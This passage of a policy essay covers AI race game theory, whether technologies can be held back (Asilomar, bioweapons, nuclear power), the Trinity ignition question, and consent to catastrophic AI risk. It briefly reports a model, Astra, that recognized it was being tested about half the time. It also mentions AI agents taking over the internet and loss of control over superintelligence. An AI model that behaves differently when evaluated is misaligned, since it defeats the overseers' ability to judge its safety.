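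If the rival is certain to rush, the size of the danger doesn't affect whether rushing is the better choice. If r is the risk from fast work and v is the value of the rival's win, careful work is worth (1 − r) × v and rushing is worth (1 − r) × (1 + v)/2. Both contain the factor 1 − r, so rushing is better whenever v is below 1, even if r is 90 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds, in a fuller model, that the size of the catastrophic risk doesn't affect whether a player decides to delay. It also finds that well-designed legal liability could discourage an unsafe launch.

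### How a lead affects the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build AI in which developers can choose any level of caution. Each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

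Consider two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower holds back as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, so s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to 1. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1), its AI has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance falls to 50 percent if e is 0.4, and the leader can be perfectly safe if e is 0.2 or less. This supports Amodei's claim that a larger lead allows more caution, but reducing enmity helps just as much.

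Their most surprising result is that information about skill can make the race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is total and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither of two teams knows its own skill or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50 percent. If both teams know both skills, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead. The average lead is a third, so the average risk rises to 67 percent. With five teams, the top two are usually closer together, and the average risk is 83 percent. The risk falls if skill matters more in the race relative to cutting corners.

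Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing an industry among more companies is dangerous. In their model, companies split limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same total over more companies shifts resources toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

They also find a critical market size, below which companies can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. This can be rational for a company that expects its competitors to expose it to the same disaster anyway. Giving every company more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. Possible remedies include mergers, limits on resources,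 binding commitments and a cautious public developer, but each helps only in some circumstances.

Cutting safety does not always speed up development, contrary to the assumption in these models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If recklessness also causes delays, a developer gains less by rushing, and the race is less dangerous than the models imply.

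### Whether China is racing

Kyle Chan told the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in written testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and instead want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. He added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for offense and defense.

Companies may have different goals from their government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company is trying to build AGI. A government could also change its mind quickly if it came to believe that AGI would decide who dominates the world, and American leaders are saying that it would. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Racing could help turn China into the rival that is given as the reason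 to race.

Outsiders know much more about Chinese AI than the Allies knew about German physics, because Chinese companies publish many of their models and anyone can test them. They know less about any secret military work there. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons program after signing a 1972 treaty banning such weapons, so seeing no signs of a race is only moderately reassuring.

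### Whether a lead would last

After the bombing of Hiroshima, many American officials expected the United States to remain the only nuclear power for a decade or more. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies at Los Alamos.

AI secrets may be even easier to steal, since a finished model is a set of files. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy models or research secrets overnight, and notes that AI companies are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. A company that races ahead without better security may therefore help its rival advance too.

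Chinese companies can also learn from American models without stealing them, through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk's article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones. That alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead, but distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about half of the difference.

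A slowdown in the United States would also slow China to some extent, because Chinese companies learn from American models. Suppose following those models gains Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold new models back for an extra six months. Chinese companies then have six months' less progress to learn from, and the true gap may hardly change. Limits on American research would shrink the American lead more, but the ChinaTalk author doesn't expect the United States to lose it.

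Computing power is probably the more durable advantage. Parrack estimates that the United States has 9 times as much of it as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Since research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, he estimates that the American company would work about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore fall behind for a while and still catch up, if controls on chip exports hold. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules people propose, short of a pause, would set American companies back by only 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power.

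### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

A lead protects people from a rushed launch only if the leader slows down. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, cited a lead of six to nine months as a reason to hurry, saying "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). Amodei sees a similar lead as time to work on safety.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks they implicitly believe a larger lead is always better, and that their anxiety doesn't depend much on the measured gap. People point to China's electricity or its many science graduates, although neither makes up for its shortage of advanced chips. If no lead is large enough, a promise to use the lead for safety means very little.

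The companies' record is mixed. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was very good at hacking. But outside testers found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and said they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. The company's rules have said since 2025 that it may relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. In September 2026, however, OpenAI cancelled the release of a newer version of Astra over safety concerns.

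A developer with a lead over its rivals could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe if it used that lead for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the leading American developers stopped. Gan imagines a company that delays developing its models by up to a year, devotes all its computing power to safety research during the delay, and then develops them at the originally planned pace. Because its computing power quadruples each year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of that power for development instead of half, and can use most of the rest for safety. In this scenario, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent.

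That result holds only if safety research is at least roughly two-thirds as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity. The rival in the model also finishes at a fixed time, but a real one could speed up or steal the leader's work during the wait.

### A race nobody wins

People who make the race argument treat AI as a weapon that will serve whoever builds it, but an uncontrolled American superintelligence would be no better for Americans than an uncontrolled Chinese one. Bauschard asks why the United States should expect to control AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. In the same essay where Amodei warns of a Chinese lead, he also warns that AI agents might soon take over the internet.

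This doesn't fully refute the argument, because there may still be some chance of controlling the AI, in which case it matters who controls it. But it makes rushing less attractive when the rival would otherwise be careful. In the two-developer example where a rival's win is worth 0.2, mutual care becomes stable if the risk from fast work is more than 43 percent, because rushing alone is then worth less than 0.57. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that some officials might still accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind unacceptable.

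The example also assumes that two developers rushing at once are no more dangerous than one. Two may well be more dangerous, since neither can stop to investigate a warning such as the Hugging Face incident without losing ground to the other. Suppose the risk is 25 percent when one developer rushes and 40 percent when both do. If the rival rushes and a win by the rival is worth 0.8, staying careful is now worth 0.60 and joining the race 0.54. If that win is worth 0.2, joining is still better, at 0.36 compared with 0.15 for staying careful.

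## Can a technology be held back?

The race argument assumes that somebody will build advanced AI whatever anyone else does. Technological determinism is the broader claim that people build any technology that is possible and useful as soon as they can, and that restraint changes only who builds it and when.

### The case that technology follows its own course

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate work, is the boldest recent statement of this view. It argues that, to a first approximation, "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physics and economic incentives. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

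Inventions depend on earlier inventions, so nobody could make a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Once the parts exist, several people often put them together at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) draws on a list of 148 such cases. Barnett and his co-founders think AI fits the pattern, because enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available in about 2020 and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

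People who doubt that transformative AI can be held back accept that some technologies have been, but think those cases were easy. Countries could do without nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity. Human cloning has been feasible for only about a generation, and would take decades to give any country an advantage. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide, they expect attempts to hold it back to fail. In the 1990s, for example, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

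### What simultaneous inventions show

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to measure how often independent invention happens, which a list of coincidences cannot show. In a 1966 survey of academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which suggests a rate of about 2.5 percent over a whole project. In structural biology, separate teams independently worked on 2.9 percent of proteins at about the same time. If there is a 3 percent chance each year that someone else will think of an abandoned idea and publish it, the chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years is 54 percent (0.97^20).

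More people work on ideas that look important in advance. If an idea has a 10 percent chance of being published each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 12 percent. People have expected AI to be important for decades, so the world would almost certainly have developed it without any particular founder or company.

But restraint can affect every inventor at once. Suppose ten teams each have a 20 percent chance of building something within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent (1 − 0.8^10), and if one team gives up, it is still 87 percent. If a rule cuts every team's chance to 2 percent, the total falls to 18 percent. Barnett and his co-founders quote the sociologist Robert Merton to support the view that inventions are inevitable, but Merton's claim depends on a concentration of researchers that a moratorium would reduce. In *Resistance to the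 Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are concentrating on the problem.

The small gaps between today's AI companies are also weaker evidence of inevitability than they look. The companies hire one another's staff and read one another's papers, and Chinese companies train models on American models' answers. Much of this is copying, which would slow down if the leading companies slowed down.

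In *Technocalvinism*, Drago points out that people have also left useful inventions unused. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but had no carts, even though the Maya built a paved road more than 60 miles long. He also argues that governments changed the course of energy technology by paying for renewable power before it could compete with coal. His main complaint is that the determinists' theory can't be proved wrong, because whenever people fail to develop a technology, determinists can say that it offered no decisive advantage. That is a fair objection to how they treat history, but it doesn't help much with AI, because nearly everyone agrees in advance that the advantage would be large.

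### The recombinant DNA pause

A famous case of scientists stopping their own work began in June 1971, when Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York called the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg to object to a planned experiment. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz had described it during a course at the laboratory. Berg's team wanted to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack warned that this might spread cancer. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

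Recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources, soon became much easier to make. In 1972 researchers found an enzyme that cut DNA with "sticky" ends, which would attach to any other DNA cut the same way. At a conference in 1973, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described what the enzyme could do, and someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the academy put Berg in charge.

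In July 1974, Berg's committee asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiments. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The committee could not enforce its request, and many scientists protested, but they all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

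On February 24, 1975, about 150 people from 13 countries, nearly all molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what to do next. They could not tell how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. When one group proposed elaborate safety rules, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had experience with germs that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions.

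Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, suggested that scientists could continue their work using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. A panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and how government agencies might take over the rules, which made the scientists more determined to agree on rules themselves.

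On the last morning, an overwhelming majority agreed that work should continue with safeguards and that "the pause is over". The pause had lasted about seven months. The final statement required stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous and still ruled out some entirely. Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against it. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

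The rules lasted much longer than the pause. Fredrickson writes that they were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978. By then, scientists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. That year researchers also used bacteria to make human insulin, which scientists had already hoped to do at the time of Asilomar, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025).

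Scientists disagreed afterwards about whether they had done the right thing. In 2008 Berg described the conference as the start of an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. He also warned that scientists need to agree on rules early, because it will be too late once companies dominate the research. Watson came to regret signing the letter. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH from 1975 to 1981, argued that the decision has to be judged in the context of its time, not by the absence of disasters since then or the wealth of knowledge that the techniques have produced.

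Berg's warning describes the main difference from AI. In 1974 most of the people who could do these experiments knew one another, depended on public funding and would lose only a few months by waiting. Genentech, the first big company in the field, was not founded until 1976.

### Germs, embryos and reactors

The Soviet government was secretly building the largest biological weapons program in history when a Soviet delegate said, at the end of the Asilomar meeting, that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

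The United States gave up its biological weapons program in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germs as weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet program grew to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how big the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty failed to stop a government that badly wanted the weapons, but the Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage from cheating, and the United States did not suffer for having stopped.

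Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. He had kept the work largely secret. Scientists around the world condemned it, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with policies on the practice prohibited it, and that none explicitly allowed it. By 2025 nobody outside He Jiankui's project was known to have produced a child from an edited embryo, though American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos.

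This restraint is impressive, since a small laboratory can do the work. But most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can avoid it by screening embryos. A government that hoped to breed better scientists would have to wait more than 20 years for the results. The case therefore fits the Mechanize founders' explanation of why people have not cloned humans.

Holding back nuclear power probably led to more deaths. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, public opposition and tighter rules helped stop the construction of new reactors in much of the West. High costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed. Many countries burned more coal and gas instead. The research site Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including the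 deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so using coal in its place would kill about 200 people a year.

Restrictions on medical research may also have done harm. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The trials might have failed, but the ban kept researchers from learning whether the vaccines worked.

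| Technology | Who wanted it | How visible the work was | Gain from cheating | Effect of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, and as yet hardly any companies | Easy to hide, but scientists wanted to publish | A few months' head start | Delayed some experiments by seven months, others for years |
| Biological weapons | Some governments and armies | Easy to hide in civilian institutes | Small for countries with nuclear weapons | Stopped some countries but not the Soviet Union |
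| Heritable genome editing | A few researchers and parents | Easy to hide until a birth | Small, because embryo screening is usually enough | Almost stopped it, at least until 2025 |
| Nuclear power | Governments and electricity companies | Very hard to hide | Little, because most countries allowed it | Redirected many countries to coal and gas |

None of these technologies offered the quick, overwhelming advantage that the Mechanize founders have in mind. Nuclear weapons did, and the founders cite them as proof that restraint fails. Restraint did not prevent the first bombs, but it was more successful at limiting their spread. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it built. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead, so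 having a substitute again helps explain the restraint.

### How AI compares

Far more people want advanced AI than wanted recombinant DNA in 1974. Fortune reported that Mechanize, on its website, estimates the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year. If AI did a tenth of that work, it would replace about $6 trillion in wages every year. A company that kept working through a pause could hope for a share of that, a much larger reward than the early publication a biologist could have hoped for by ignoring Berg's letter.

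Grace replies that an AI likely to destroy its makers has no value to them, however useful it looks. She points out that people eat hardly any sand, and that this takes no treaty because nobody wants to eat it. But people disagree about the danger of AI, which weakens her answer, and a company may earn a great deal from each model before the one that causes a disaster.

Training a large AI model is easier to detect than growing germs because it takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, nearly all of them made with machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Carlsmith, the philosopher who estimated the risk from power-seeking AI and now works at Anthropic, thinks this narrow supply chain gives significant leverage to anyone trying to restrain AI. He also worries that an international system strong enough to use that leverage would concentrate power. Satellites can find a large data center, but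 they can't show what its chips are computing.

The leverage also weakens over time. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 550 in five years (100,000 ÷ 2^7.5). A fixed limit on chips would therefore mostly delay AI systems of a given capability, unless it also slowed the research that makes training more efficient.

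Trained models are much harder to control than the training itself. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) notes that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex facilities, while AI models spread at little cost once released. Each new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, but anyone with a model's files can copy them. The failed attempt to restrict encryption is a good precedent for released models, but a weaker one for training, because a programmer could write encryption software at home and nobody can train a leading AI model that way. Restraint is therefore most likely to work before a model is trained, and least likely after its files become public.

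A permanent halt to AI would be harder to achieve than any of the cases in the table because the potential gains are so large. A delay is more realistic, because the chips are hard to make and large data centers are hard to hide. Even the Mechanize founders accept that people may be able to delay a transformative technology. They oppose delaying AI mainly because they expect AI to bring cures and wealth, which is a separate argument from inevitability.

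### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

When Grace published her essay in December 2022, many people who feared AI thought slowing it down was hopeless. She found this odd because some of them had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, yet thought it delusional to try to coordinate enough people to stop a dangerous one. Grace was not sure that any particular measure would help, but she thought people should start from the guess that slowing some AI research "probably" made sense, and think hard before ruling it out.

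She meant something broader than a worldwide ban. Funders could spend less on AI, researchers could move to safer projects, and companies could hold back one type of system until they had strong evidence that it was safe. She argued that even a year or two of delay would be valuable because safety research would continue in the meantime. Politics and public opinion can also change quickly, she argued, as they did when COVID spread in early 2020.

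She also questioned whether a country or company has to race just because its rival does. In one of her models, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and an AI built without enough safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom. Each side's safety research is half as useful to the other side as to itself. The best strategy is still to put all effort into safety and let the rival win, because this makes the rival's AI much safer. Grace admits that the model probably isn't very good, and it assumes that the rival will use the research. But it shows that racing can be a mistake even when the other side is already doing it.

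Some people had warned advocates of a slowdown that campaigning for it would make enemies of AI researchers. Grace expected many researchers to be sympathetic, since they shared the advocates' fears. Events in 2026 support her. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked for the tools needed to pace AI development, and leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development.

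She had also guessed, while admitting she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown. So far this looks too optimistic. OpenAI and Meta have held back particular models for weeks or months, but AI capabilities have kept growing quickly. It is much harder for a company to slow down alone than to say that everyone should. No government has yet required all the leading developers to slow down together, so nobody knows whether such a rule would work.

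## Who may accept a risk for everyone?

Someone could think that building advanced AI is a gamble worth taking and still object that the wrong people are deciding to take it. If AI can kill everyone, the heads of a few companies are risking the lives of eight billion people, hardly any of whom have agreed. Physicists had to consider a similar gamble while they were designing the atomic bomb.

### Igniting the atmosphere

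In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to make an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train east to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan quoted in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

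A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Very hot air gives off X-rays, which carry heat away from the burning region because air is transparent to them. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a secret report of August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Even then, the losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

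The report still concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". It was written thirteen months after Trinity, the first nuclear test, which took place on July 16, 1945, but critics of AI companies sometimes quote this conclusion as if the physicists had written it and then gone ahead with the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but the historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, has seen only a reference to it. Bethe said that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test.

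Later work proved him right. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured nitrogen fusion and found that it happens less often than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979, two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could ignite under any circumstances.

It is harder to say how confident an outsider should have been in 1945. A calculation that rules out a disaster can still contain a mistake. Suppose one careful calculation in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster in those cases is 1 in 100. The risk is then 1 in 100,000, even if the calculation puts it at zero. Bomb physicists did make a serious mistake in 1954, when they assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted, and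 its fallout reached inhabited islands.

Few people at the time heard that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. General Groves, who ran the bomb project, knew by the night of the test, when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. Groves was displeased but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). James Conant, the Harvard president who helped oversee the project for the government, also knew. When the flash lasted longer than he had expected, he thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire.

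According to a reader's comment on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Daniel Ellsberg, the former defense analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the danger with American civilian authorities. That may be too strong, since Conant was arguably such an authority, but neither Congress nor the public had any chance to object. Hitler did hear about a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of ruling a glowing star, although that is not why Germany gave up on the bomb.

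### Compton's limit

People who write about AI often say that Compton set a limit of three in a million on the chance of destroying the world. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the risk had been higher, and that the calculations put it slightly lower.

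The 1946 report contains no probability, or anything from which to calculate one. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. However, the physicist Adrian Kent infers in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that Compton probably did give the number, because he seems never to have corrected the article, though it made him look like a man who had gambled with humanity. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head".

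Compton's memoir sets a stricter standard. He wrote that unless the physicists firmly concluded that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea, "those bombs must never be made" (quoted in CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test*, 2025). He thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test.

Even if the figure of three in a million is genuine, it is far lower than some estimates of the risk from AI. In 1945 it would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, Business Today reported. That is over 30,000 times Compton's limit and means more than 800 million expected deaths at today's population.

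Hubinger's number is a judgment rather than a calculation like Bethe's, and it could be much too high. That is a weak defense of the AI companies, because many of the people who study AI risk most closely think catastrophe is a real possibility, whereas the physicists who had studied ignition most closely agreed that it would not happen. A better defense is that AI might also save a great many lives, which a test explosion in the desert could not do.

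Kent's own subject was a particle collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island. Around 2000, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over ten years, and called this a "safe and stringent" limit. Kent multiplied it by six billion people and got 120 deaths. No government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, he argued, so the limit was not reassuring by itself. (It was only an upper limit, and the true risk was probably zero.)

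He then compared the collider with British rules for nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. By the same standard, the risk of killing everyone on Earth could be no more than roughly 1 in 1,000 trillion a year. Kent admits that this ignores what people gain from an experiment. The omission may not matter much for a collider, which mostly produces knowledge, but it matters a great deal for AI, because a rule this strict would forbid the technology even if it were almost certain to save billions of lives.

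### The taxi driver and the passengers

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sensible passenger would refuse, since the jump would save only five minutes and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car.

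Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. In Altman's case, nobody knew the odds, far more lives were at stake, and, unlike the driver, he did not ask the people at risk. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty to hold back. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the paper's date, and no catastrophe followed. This is little evidence against the argument, which is mainly about much more capable systems.

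The comparison is weakest on the benefits. If each passenger has 40 years left, a 1 percent risk of death shortens each one's life by about five months on average, in exchange for saving five minutes. People who expect AI to cure aging think it offers a far better trade. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack, and waiting at the bridge would raise her chance of dying by 20 percentage points. She would probably want the driver to jump, and the others might not. The driver then has more reason to ask, because the passengers' interests conflict. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery leaves the same question open, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission and everyone would be the patient in this case.

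The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. His own was 2 percent in 2023, partly because he hoped AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49). So a company that asks for consent to a risk has to say whether that risk covers one model or the whole project.

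### Who would have to agree

In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that anything weaker should not be called informed consent. But if everyone affected by a large project could veto it, nobody could build a railway or a power station. Häggström accepts this and asks for collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, he wanted agreement from "a solid majority of the world's population".

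No institution can hold a world vote on whether to accept the risk, and the result might depend heavily on which countries took part. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of people in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Respondents were probably thinking of chatbots and cameras, but the gap suggests Americans can't speak for everyone. Children, who make up almost a third of humanity and would have the most years to lose, could not vote.

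A majority might also be wrong to accept the risk on everyone's behalf. If 51 percent of people voted for a 10 percent chance of extinction, the other 49 percent could fairly say that no vote gives anyone the right to impose that risk on them. Democracies usually protect a few basic rights from majorities, and the right not to be killed is the most basic one. A majority vote is still much fairer than a decision by one company's board, but it doesn't make the risk voluntary for the people who voted no.

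Some critics deny that there is anything special about imposing a risk on others. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people endanger others every day by driving to work or passing on the flu. This is a good answer to the view that it is always wrong to endanger people without asking them. But a 20-mile drive in the United States has only about a 1-in-4-million chance of ending in a death. Drivers also need licenses and insurance, and elected governments set the speed limits. This is roughly the kind of collective permission Häggström wants for AI.

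Delay raises a harder problem, because the people who die during it never agreed to wait for the technology that might have saved them. A ban would also stop a dying patient from taking a risk she would gladly accept. Many philosophers think killing people is worse than failing to save them, which gives some reason to treat waiting as the default. Others reject the distinction, and it would give the patient little comfort.

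The symmetry is incomplete, though, because people who decide they were too cautious can still build AI later, while nobody can reverse an extinction. Building it later doesn't help those who die during the wait, so their interests should count in the vote. Holding a vote may also add less delay than it seems to. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to wait more than nine years even if only people now alive count, which would leave time for several elections.

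### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. The open letter called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. Neither is enough alone, so even a perfectly safe superintelligence would remain prohibited until the public strongly supported it.

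The risk of atmospheric ignition would have passed the first test, because the physicists who knew about it agreed that the bomb was safe in that respect. It would have failed the second because the public didn't know that the bomb existed.

Besides Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI; Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple; Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Paolo Benanti, who has advised the Vatican on AI. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. The heads of the leading AI companies did not, although at least one OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, did. The list shows that the worry crosses party lines, but it can't show what most people think, because people who disagreed didn't sign.

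Polls are better evidence of that. The Future of Life Institute commissioned one shortly before it published the statement. ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban, had commissioned another from YouGov in Britain. Gallup ran a third with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with keeping the United States ahead of China.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
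|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law prohibit "smarter-than-human" AI? | 60 percent in favor |
| Gallup, April and May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80 percent for rules, 9 percent for speed |
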